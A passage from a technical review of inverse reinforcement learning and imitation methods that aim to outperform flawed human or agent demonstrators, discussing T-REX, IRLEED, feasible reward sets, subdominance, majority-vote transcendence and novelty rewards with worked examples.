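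4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the learned reward, with no further human input.

The loss in the third step is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the predicted totals $\hat R_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}},$$

where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that clip $\tau_j$ comes from the better demonstration. Some of the labels are wrong, since a good game can have a dull half-minute, but cutting the games into clips gives the network far more training examples than 66 pairs would. The learner never needs to know which buttons the demonstrator pressed. Brown and colleagues also hid the score and the number of lives from the network, so it could not simply learn to read them off the screen.

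The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. The researchers first ranked the demonstrations by true score, then repeated the experiment with rankings from paid workers who compared the games two at a time.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' rankings | T-REX, workers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
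| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. With the workers' rankings, it still beat the best demonstration in five. Two methods that imitate the demonstrator did much worse, and neither matched the best demonstration in any game. The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

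The same method worked on two of three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. From demonstrations that covered at most 12.5 units of distance, a cheetah-like robot learned to cover 46.9, while training on the true reward reached 199. A one-legged hopper went from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 reached by training on the true reward. A four-legged robot called Ant improved from 1.6 to 4.9 with poor demonstrations. With better demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6, T-REX reached only 7.3.

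Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the robot demonstrations by when the partly trained agent had produced them, on the assumption that later attempts were better. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. So watching a novice practise might be enough, provided the novice is improving.

When trained on real games by human novices, T-REX outscored the best novice in some games but not others. It scored 6,869 in Q*bert, where the best novice had 875, and 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best novice had 4,210. It also won in Space Invaders. But it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600, and did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman. Both games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while balancing several goals. The novices T-REX beat were also weak players. An earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations that included a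 Q*bert game worth 99,450 points, about three times what T-REX reached with the true ranking.

A high score doesn't show that the learner found the right reward either. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly for games that scored higher than the demonstrations. The policy scored well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the network learned to assign higher rewards to longer games, whether or not they led to a win.

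### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose someone ranks three attempts to drive a robot through a warehouse and the learner records two features of each, progress and collisions.

| Attempt | Progress | Collisions | Reward: 1 per unit of progress | Reward: −2 per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 4 | 2 | −8 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 4 | −6 |
| Best | 6 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| New | 10 | 5 | 10 | −10 |

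A reward for progress alone fits the ranking, and so does a penalty for collisions alone. With the weights in the table, both score the middle attempt 2 points above the worst and the best 2 points above the middle, so they have the same loss. But a new attempt with progress of 10 and 5 collisions would score far above all three demonstrations under the progress reward and below all three under the collision penalty.

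Let $w_p$ be the reward for a unit of progress and $w_c$ the penalty for a collision. Each step up the ranking has 2 more units of progress and 1 fewer collision, which adds $2w_p + w_c$ to the reward, so every reward for which this sum is positive fits the ranking. That includes $w_p = 1$ and $w_c = -1$, which rewards a collision as much as a unit of progress. More demonstrations with the same trade-off between progress and collisions would not rule out any of these rewards.

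A demonstration off that line would narrow the possible rewards. If a fourth demonstration made progress of 7 with 4 collisions and the person ranked it below the best one, the learner could infer that $w_p < 2w_c$. The penalty for a collision must then be larger than the reward for half a unit of progress, which rules out the reward for progress alone and the one that favours collisions. The new attempt beats the best demonstration only if the penalty is smaller than the reward for one and a third units, so the learner still can't tell which is better. A ranking is therefore most useful when the demonstrations differ in many separate ways, and least useful when one kind of skill improves everything at once. Demonstrations from partly trained agents may often have this second problem, since most aspects of their play improve together.

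### Rankings made with noise

D-REX (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2020), a follow-up to T-REX, doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. As Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy's actions, ranks the resulting trajectories from noisiest to least noisy, and applies the T-REX loss. The idea is that a competent driver who turns the wheel at random half the time will drive worse, and the learner can infer what the driver wants from what goes wrong.

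D-REX's ranking is correct only if noise makes the behaviour worse. For the driver with the out-of-date map, who takes the lane every morning, noise improves it. The lane is worth −3 and the main road −2. If the copied driver picks a route at random on half the mornings, the average rises to −2.75, and with completely random choices it rises to −2.5. D-REX would rank these trajectories in the wrong order and learn a reward that favours lanes.

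Even with a correct ranking, the learner improves on the demonstrator only if the learned reward is accurate enough. A simple version of the condition follows from the discounted sum. If the learned reward is within $e$ of the true reward in every state, it misjudges the value of any policy by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The policy that is best under the learned reward therefore loses at most twice that amount under the true one, and it beats the demonstrator if

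$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrator}) > \frac{2e}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the value of a policy under the true reward and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The driver with the old map falls short by 1 and has a discount factor of 0.8, so the learned reward would have to be accurate to within 0.1. Poor demonstrators make the condition easier to satisfy because they leave more room for improvement. But it guarantees only that the learner does better than the demonstrator, not that it has found the right reward.

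Chen, Paleja and Gombolay's self-supervised reward regression (SSRR) also relies on added noise but replaces the pairwise comparisons with regression. The reward network learns to predict how much performance falls at each noise level, whereas D-REX uses only the order. This extra information doesn't help with a driver whose performance rises with noise.

### Labelled failures

A demonstration can also be useful because it failed. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) extended maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations labelled as successes or failures. Their algorithm searches for a policy whose feature counts match those of the successes, as in the original method, but differ from those of the failures. Brown and colleagues point out that the algorithm needs these labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

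In the warehouse, suppose a successful attempt and a failed one both have progress of 6, but the successful attempt has 2 collisions and the failed one has 5. Only the collisions differ, so a learner with these two features must attribute the failure to them. Near-successes are the most informative failures because they leave few possible explanations. If the failed attempt had also made less progress, the learner would face the same ambiguity as in the ranking.

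### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When nobody supplies rankings or labels, the learner can try to estimate how good each demonstrator is from their behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method for this called IRLEED. They assume that all the demonstrators are trying to achieve the same true reward $r$, but that demonstrator $i$ perceives it with a bias $b_i$ and chooses with precision $\beta_i$:

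$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{r + b_i}(s,a)\big).$$

Someone with a low $\beta_i$ pursues the right goal but makes many errors, while someone with a large $b_i$ pursues the wrong goal, perhaps very consistently. The learner fits $r$, the biases and the precisions jointly by maximum likelihood. It adjusts each person's bias until the model matches that person's feature counts, and adjusts the shared reward to a weighted average over everyone, with more weight on people with higher precision.

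The likelihood doesn't prevent the learner from setting the shared reward to zero and explaining each person entirely by their own bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani address this by penalising large biases, which makes the shared reward a kind of consensus. If three equally precise people perceive the reward for progress as 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the consensus is 1. If they perceive it as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 because they share a tendency to undervalue progress, the consensus is 0.5, and the learner can't detect the error. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

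In experiments, the method did well when the demonstrators were poor. In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, it improved on ordinary maximum entropy learning by an average of 30.3%. In Lunar Lander, with three demonstrators who were both imprecise and biased, the learned policy earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return. A comparable method that treated all the demonstrations as coming from one person earned 0.68 times that return. When the demonstrators were already good, both methods roughly matched the best one. The researchers gave each simulated demonstrator a separate random bias, which is the kind of error the model assumes, and independent errors tend to cancel.

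Another experiment mixed games by a trained Atari agent with games by skilled human players, recorded under slightly different conditions. Adding the human games raised IRLEED's average score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q*bert, while the comparison method hardly improved. IRLEED reduces the harm from bad data, but in the Hopper simulation, mixing one expert demonstration with two poorer ones still gave worse results than the expert demonstration alone, so it would have been better to know which demonstrator to trust.

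### What a poor driver adds to a good one

The methods so far produce a single reward function. Another approach keeps the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations and the stated assumptions about their quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with one optimal expert and adds other demonstrators who fall short by at most a known amount. For example, a racing team can observe professionals, test drivers and talented young drivers.

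In the commute example, a poor driver's behaviour limits how bad the lane can be. Suppose the learner knows every reward except the lane's. An optimal driver takes the main road every morning, which is worth −2, so the lane route must be worth −2 or less, but the lane's own reward could still be minus one million. Suppose the learner also observes the driver with the old map, who always takes the lane, and knows that this driver falls short of the optimum by at most 1. The lane route must then be worth at least −3, which puts the lane's own reward between −2.5 and −1.25.

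Poiani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With an optimal expert alone, an action that the expert avoids can be almost arbitrarily bad. Each additional demonstrator who takes that action limits how bad it can be, and the limit is tighter the more often they take it and the closer they are to optimal. A demonstrator adds nothing if they behave exactly like the expert or if their suboptimality bound is so loose that every policy meets it.

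Poiani and colleagues show that learning the smaller set never takes less data than learning from the expert alone. It can take much more when the poorer demonstrators rarely choose some of their actions, because the learner has to estimate those small probabilities. They also show that when the poorer demonstrators are close enough to optimal, sampling every state and action equally often is about as efficient as any method can be.

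### Flawed demonstrators only

Kim and colleagues remove the optimal expert. Let $d_k$ be the occupancy measure of demonstrator $k$, scaled so that its entries sum to 1, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the declared bound on that demonstrator's shortfall. A reward function $r$ is feasible if

$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where the maximum is over the occupancy measures of all possible policies. In other words, nobody may do worse under $r$ than their bound allows. To fix the scale, rewards are never negative and sum to 1. The maximum depends on the reward but not on the demonstrator, so a linear programme can handle all the constraints at once.

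Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but never grow. It shrinks if the new demonstrator's shortfall under some reward in the set exceeds their bound. Two flawed demonstrators can therefore be more informative than either alone. Suppose there are three actions, and one person splits their time equally between a and b, while another splits theirs equally between a and c. Each has a bound of 0.5. The first person's behaviour is consistent with a reward of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. The second person never takes b, so they would fall short by 1 under that reward, and their constraint excludes it.

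Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the feasible set comes to the right one. They measure error as the most that the policy that is optimal under the true reward could fall short under any reward left in the set. They assume that no declared bound is too low.

According to one theorem, the error is at most the distance from the demonstrators, or from some mixture of them, to the optimal policy, plus the corresponding bound. If a demonstrator takes the better of two actions 90% of the time, the distance is 0.2, so with a bound of 0.1 the error is at most 0.3. This result is reassuring but unsurprising, because it only helps when the demonstrators are already nearly optimal.

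The other theorem allows every demonstrator to be poor, as long as they are poor in sufficiently different ways. Call a reward wrong if its optimal policy would fall short by more than a tolerance δ. The error is at most δ if every wrong reward is ruled out by some demonstrator who meets two conditions. First, the demonstrator's shortfall under some correct reward must be within δ of their declared bound. Second, moving from that correct reward to the wrong one must widen the gap between the optimal policy and the demonstrator, which pushes the shortfall over the bound.

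Taken literally, this second condition is very demanding. Suppose a reward is positive only for an action the optimal policy never takes, and zero otherwise. The optimal policy gets no reward, so its lead over a demonstrator can't have grown, and the condition fails unless δ is large enough to make such rewards irrelevant. The constraints may still exclude this reward directly, because demonstrators who never take the action also get nothing and fall far short of the maximum possible under it. But if all of them take the action, the constraints don't exclude the reward. The demonstrators' errors therefore have to differ for the constraints to help, since a hundred drivers with the same out-of-date map tell the learner no more about the map than one does.

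### Where other methods fail

To show that their approach can succeed where others don't, Kim and colleagues construct a counterexample for maximum entropy learning and another for ranking.

In the maximum entropy case, each demonstrator chooses between a good action and a bad one. One reliable demonstrator takes the good action 90% of the time, say, and has a bound of 0.1. Nine unreliable ones always take the bad action and have a bound of 1, which every policy satisfies. The unreliable demonstrators therefore don't constrain the feasible set, and under every reward in it the bad action is better by at most 0.11, if it is better at all. A maximum entropy learner with the same β for everyone gives all the reward to the bad action, which makes up 91% of the data. Using different values of β doesn't help as long as they are fixed and positive, because enough unreliable demonstrators will always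 outweigh the reliable one. But a learner that gave the unreliable demonstrators a β of zero would ignore them too, so the example mainly shows the risk of giving everyone a positive β.

The ranking counterexample has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two mostly take the second, and one always takes the third. The learner receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the better demonstrators above the worst. Two favour the second action and one favours the best, so the Bradley–Terry loss gives all the reward to the second action.

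The example shows that an incomplete set of correct comparisons can lead to the wrong reward, but it is weaker evidence against T-REX than it seems. It leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones, which T-REX would include because it takes its pairs from a full ranking. If we add both comparisons, the same loss gives all the reward to the best action. The example also includes an optimal demonstrator with a bound of zero, which makes the problem easy for the feasible-set method.

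### Portals and arithmetic

The experiments test demonstrators with different gaps in their knowledge. On a 20 × 20 grid, Kim and colleagues placed 20 portals that carry a traveller from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals and took the best route using only those. The table shows how far the optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower values are better.

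| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The case in which each demonstrator knows one different portal is more interesting, because every demonstrator still performs poorly. Together they know all 20 portals, and the feasible-set method combines their knowledge almost perfectly, while maximum entropy learning barely improves.

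A test with a small language model gave a similar but weaker result. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by calling up to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew a single tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked whether the trained model gave a higher score to a correct answer than to one with a single wrong tool. It did so 63.7% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% of the time when trained on all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

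The setup of both comparisons somewhat favours the new method. The feasible set still contains many rewards, including a constant one, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy they assume is much worse. In the arithmetic task, the baseline answer replaced every tool with "unknown". The maximum entropy method had no such example of bad behaviour and used a fixed β of 1 for every demonstrator. A comparison with IRLEED, which estimates each demonstrator's precision and bias, would have been more informative. The arithmetic test also measured only how the model scored answers, and didn't train a model to produce better ones.

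### When the declared bound is too low

The approach depends on the declared bounds, and it is not obvious where they would come from. To say that someone is within 0.1 of optimal, you have to know the scale of the reward that the learner is trying to infer. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues used 0.1 for every demonstrator, including those who knew one portal and those who knew nearly all. They didn't test what happens when a bound is wrong.

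In the commute example, a bound that is too small can lead the learner to take the worse route. The driver with the old map falls short by 1, but suppose the analyst trusts this driver's confidence and declares a bound of 0.4. The lane route must then be worth at least −2.4, which excludes its true value of −3. This does no harm while the main road is worth −2 and the learner has seen the optimal driver take it. Now suppose heavier traffic lowers the main road to −2.5. The lane is better under every reward left in the set, so the learner takes it and gets −3. With the correct bound of 1, the set would have included some rewards that favour the lane and others that favour the main road, and the learner could have recognised that it didn't know which was better.

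A bound that is too high rules out too few rewards. With a bound of 5, the lane route could be worth anything down to −7, so the poor driver's behaviour would tell the learner very little. The second theorem of Kim and colleagues also requires a demonstrator whose real shortfall is within δ of the declared one. An analyst who adds a safety margin to every bound protects the true reward from exclusion but may lose the theorem's guarantee.

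Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with generous values and lowering them gradually, while checking how well the result performs on held-out tests and how badly it violates the constraints. In the exact version of the method, violations are a poor guide to whether the bounds are too low, because a constant reward makes everyone optimal and so satisfies the constraints even if every bound is zero. Performance on held-out tests is a better guide, but measuring it requires an independent way to judge behaviour, and a learner with that would have less need to infer the reward from flawed demonstrations.

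Comparisons that include a margin can expose a bound that is too low. Kim and colleagues let the analyst add the constraint that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount. For example, a passenger who has tried both routes might report that the main road is better by at least 0.5. No reward can satisfy this and also keep the lane driver within 0.4 of the optimum, so the linear programme has no solution and the analyst knows that something is wrong. If the passenger reported only that the main road is at least as good as the lane, the analyst would not detect the error, because a reward that makes the two routes equal satisfies both constraints.

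## Can a learner beat its demonstrators without identifying their reward?

A learner can beat its demonstrators without identifying their reward if it has some other basis for preferring one behaviour to another. The designer may know which features are good and which are bad. Demonstrators may make different mistakes, so that their most common choice is better than most individuals' choices. Or the task may happen to reward trying new things. Methods that rely on these conditions need no rankings and no declared bounds on anyone's skill, unlike those in the previous section.

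### Knowing good from bad, but not how good or how bad

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) removed the limit that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching places on the learner's performance. It assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, for instance that speed is good and collisions are bad, but doesn't require anyone to know how much each feature matters.

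They treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a random mixture ψ of policies, and an opponent chooses the feature weights $w$ that make it look worst beside the demonstrator:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top\big(\mu(\psi) - \mu_E\big).$$

Here $\mu(\psi)$ and $\mu_E$ are the feature expectations of the learner and the demonstrator, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The value $v^*$ is never negative, because the learner's best policy for any fixed weights is at least as good as the demonstrator's, and in a game of this kind it doesn't matter who chooses first. The learner therefore achieves at least the demonstrator's value plus $v^*$, minus a small error from limited data and computation.

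Suppose a demonstrator in the warehouse makes progress of 6 with 2 collisions. The robot can drive cautiously, for progress of 6 and no collisions, or fast, for progress of 10 and 4 collisions. If it drives fast on a quarter of its runs, it averages progress of 7 with 1 collision. This is better than the demonstrator by 1 on both features, so the robot gains 1 whatever the weights are. A robot that knew the weights could gain more. If only progress mattered, driving fast every time would gain 4, and if only collisions mattered, driving cautiously every time would gain 2. The guarantee also applies only to averages, and a quarter of the runs still have 4 collisions.

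To find such a mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. At the end, it picks at random among the policies it has found.

Syed and Schapire tested their method in a driving simulator. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's learner kept the speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The learner drove at medium speed and did neither. It did the same with no demonstrator at all, so its good driving there came from the designer's knowledge of the features. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature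 and its negation. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

### Beating each demonstration on every cost

Beating the average demonstration is a low standard when quality varies a lot. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the learner with each demonstration separately. A behaviour dominates a demonstration if it is no worse on any cost feature. No positive weighting of those costs can then favour the demonstration, even if every demonstrator has different weights. The paper measures how superhuman a behaviour is by the share of demonstrations it dominates. Ziebart and colleagues point out in their slides that the set of behaviours that dominate every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and can become empty. This may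 happen with only two demonstrators, if one is fast and the other never collides.

They therefore minimise the subdominance, which measures how far a behaviour ξ is from dominating a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ by a margin:

$$\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\xi) = \sum_k \big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\big) + 1\big]_+ .$$

$f_k$ is the $k$-th cost, $\alpha_k$ sets how sensitive the measure is to that cost, and $[x]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose both sensitivities are 1 and a robot takes 5 minutes and has 2 collisions. Against a demonstration with 8 minutes and 1 collision, time contributes 0 to the subdominance and collisions contribute 2. Against a clumsy demonstration with 12 minutes and 6 collisions, the subdominance is zero, so that demonstration has no influence on learning. A maximum entropy learner would still adjust its reward to make the clumsy demonstration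 more likely.

The training objective is

$$\min_{w,\,\alpha\,\ge\,0}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha\big(\xi^*(w),\tilde\xi_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\alpha\rVert^2,$$

where $\xi^*(w)$ is the cheapest behaviour under cost weights $w$. The learner computes this behaviour, picks out the demonstrations it does not yet beat by the margin, and raises the weights on the costs where it falls short. These weights only steer the planner and need not be any demonstrator's own.

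The guarantee depends on how many demonstrations still constrain the solution at the end of training. If 40 out of 200 do, the learner will on average dominate at least 80% of new demonstrations from the same population.

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to a target 300 times. The six costs were squared distance from the target, squared speed and squared acceleration, each measured along and across the direct line to the target. The learned behaviour dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum entropy learning, which reached 72% at best when the slowest training demonstrations were discarded. Real human data are unusual in this literature, but the test measures dominance on the same six costs used in training, so it doesn't establish that people care about those costs when they point at things.

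In later work, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) drop the weights and train a policy directly on the subdominance. They assume that demonstrators aim for acceptable behaviour, not the best possible, and report that their policies meet the demonstrator's standard more often than those of existing methods. They claim only competitive results on the true reward. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) applies the idea to decisions about people, aiming to outperform human decision-makers on accuracy and several measures of fairness at once.

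Dominance covers only the features the designer lists. Suppose warehouse staff drive slowly because some parcels are fragile, but the designer lists only time and collisions. Their slowness then looks like a mistake, and a robot can dominate all of them while breaking parcels. Choosing which features to list, and whether more of each is good or bad, is another normative assumption, and the guarantee doesn't reveal whether a feature is missing.

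### Taking a vote

Suppose five chess players each choose between a good move and a bad one, and each independently finds the good one 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least three players are, which happens with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. With 101 such players, the probability would be about 98%. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

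Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that training a model only to imitate can produce the effect of this kind of vote. A model that predicts the moves of many players learns what share of them would choose each move. Sampling moves in those proportions is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen player make each move. They prove that this can't beat the best player if all players contribute equally in every position. But lowering a setting called temperature makes the most probable move more likely to be sampled. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always plays that move, which is the players' most common choice.

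This also works with a single noisy demonstrator, such as the driver who takes the main road on 80% of mornings.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The input was the text of the moves, with no board, rules or ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. In games by the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the share of moves that the chess engine Stockfish rated best from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This would be expected if the low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

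The strongest players' games did not help, Zhang and colleagues suggest, because a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. Consistent with this, moves in common positions were less varied in the datasets with higher caps. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because there were only three datasets and few common positions outside the opening and the endgame. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

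### When the voters share a mistake

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied voting with simulated experts who wrote sentences about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest. A small language model trained on sentences from 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. When the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with far less than half the vote.

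People who know little about a subject often share the same misconception. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still succeed if experts write more about what they know. If nine laypeople each make the same false claim about the law once, and a lawyer makes the correct claim ten times, the correct claim is more common. In the paper's experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough specialists, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. However, the simulated experts seem to have made their errors independently, so the experiment tests specialisation better than it tests shared misconceptions.

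They also asked questions that no single expert could answer because each of the two facts required was known to a different expert. A larger model answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Guessing from simple patterns got 20%. This goes beyond voting because nobody demonstrated the answers. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) similarly finds that chess models can apply known rules on boards unlike any in training, though following the rules on such boards is easier than playing well.

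Work from 2026 makes the cost of shared errors more precise. If the errors of $n$ voters have correlation ρ, then according to *Odds Law* (2026) their vote share fluctuates as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.25, five voters are worth 2.5, and no number of voters is worth more than 4. Correlation alone doesn't stop a large vote from reaching the right answer. The vote fails on the questions where a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters there only makes the wrong answer more certain.

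People often poll several language models, which provides a test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models, likewise concludes that some error remains however large the committee is. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that errors are more strongly correlated among more capable models, much as stronger chess players chose more similar moves.

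### Rewarding the learner for novelty

Voting needs many demonstrators. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, used a fragment of play in each of six Atari games, a tenth of what a player does before losing a first life. The player was itself a reinforcement learning agent trained on the true score. Their method, ILDE, trains a policy on the sum of three rewards:

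$$r(s,a) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(s,a) + b(s).$$

The imitation reward $r$ comes from a network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and is high when the two look alike. The curiosity reward $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of a model trained only on the demonstration to predict what happens next, so it is high when events differ from those in the demonstration. The exploration bonus $b$ is high for states unlike those the learner has recently visited.

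| Game | Demonstrator | ILDE | ILDE ÷ demonstrator | ILDE without the imitation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 11,453 | 6.0 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 64,498 | 7.3 | 60,931 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 59,109 | 2.6 | 43,708 |
| Q*bert | 6,246 | 70,566 | 11.3 | 54,169 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 23,716 | 3.6 | 27,495 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 25,361 | 1.1 | 16,526 |

ILDE averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score. The results varied widely across the ten runs of each game, and in Q*bert and Star Gunner the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

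Most of the improvement came from rewarding novelty. Without the imitation reward, the method still averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score, while an earlier imitation method without either novelty term scored 0.37 times. The demonstration mattered somewhat, because the curiosity reward depends on a model trained on it. But the learner can hardly have inferred the game's goal from a fragment of play.

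Exploration bonuses probably suit these games unusually well. Players see new screens by surviving and clearing levels, and dying sends them back to a familiar one, so seeking novelty and scoring points often require the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the two align. On simulated robots, it improved on an earlier curiosity method by less than it did in the games, scoring 998 against 997 on a walking task and 1,878 against 1,447 on a hopping task. In the warehouse, seeking novelty could be harmful. A careful demonstration contains no crashes, so the prediction model would predict them poorly and the learner would earn a curiosity reward for crashing.

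### A mistake that every driver makes

Suppose every driver in town has the out-of-date map and takes the lane. An imitator at low temperature also takes the lane, more consistently than any of them. A learner with a curiosity bonus is drawn to the main road because nobody has demonstrated it, and the main road happens to be the better route. If every driver had correctly chosen the main road, the same bonus would have drawn the learner into the lane.

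Dominance can correct a shared mistake when the correction makes nothing on the list worse, as with the driver who tried to hit other cars. The old map is a harder case. Suppose the designer lists two costs, steps in traffic and steps on a rough surface. In the discounted frequencies from the original table, the lane route has 0 steps in traffic and 0.8 on a rough surface, while the main road has 1 in traffic and 0 on a rough surface. The main road is better overall, because a rough step costs 2.5 times as much as a step in traffic. But any mixture that includes it has more traffic than the drivers had, so the safest policy in Syed and Schapire's game is to take the lane every morning. To do better, the learner would have to know how the two costs compare, which is the part of the reward it was supposed to do without.

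## What can replace demonstrations when people cannot perform the task?

Nearly all the methods so far learn from people who can do the task, even if badly. When nobody can, people may still be able to show the desired end state, describe what ruins an attempt, or tell a better result from a worse one. For some tasks, a program can check the result. The hardest tasks are those whose results people can't reliably judge either.

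### Showing the goal through a clumsy joystick

An operator may know exactly what a robot arm should do but be unable to make it do it. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies a joystick that controls one axis of the arm at a time. The operator picks up an object in a series of slow, separate movements, although the arm could make them all at once. A learner that copies the operator will also move slowly, one axis at a time.

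The LfCD-GRIP method ignores the operator's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. A network $f$ learns to assign a proximity of $\delta^k$ to a state that is $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration, where $\delta$ is a little below 1. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the gain in proximity, $f(s') - f(s)$.

Earlier versions of this idea pushed the proximity of every state the robot visited towards zero, to stop the network overestimating unfamiliar states. Doing so discourages shortcuts. Suppose a demonstration takes ten steps, δ is 0.9, and the robot could reach the goal in five steps by leaving the demonstrated path. The start has a proximity of 0.35, so the first step off the path loses 0.35, and the robot recovers it only on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 0.612 for the shortcut and 0.617 for the demonstrated path, so the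 robot keeps to the slower path.

Li and colleagues fill in the missing values from the robot's own attempts. They run the network several times on each state with random parts switched off, and trust its output if the results vary no more than those for the least certain demonstrated state. When an attempt leaves one trusted state and later reaches another, they give the states in between proximities that rise smoothly. In the example, the four states on the shortcut get 0.43, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.81. The shortcut's value is then 0.636, so the robot takes it.

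On a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and LfCD-GRIP was the only method tested that found the diagonal. In a simulated maze it always reached the goal, while direct copying succeeded 12% of the time. On a real arm, it picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds. A policy that copied the operator took 100. (The paper calls this ten times faster, but the figures give about eight.)

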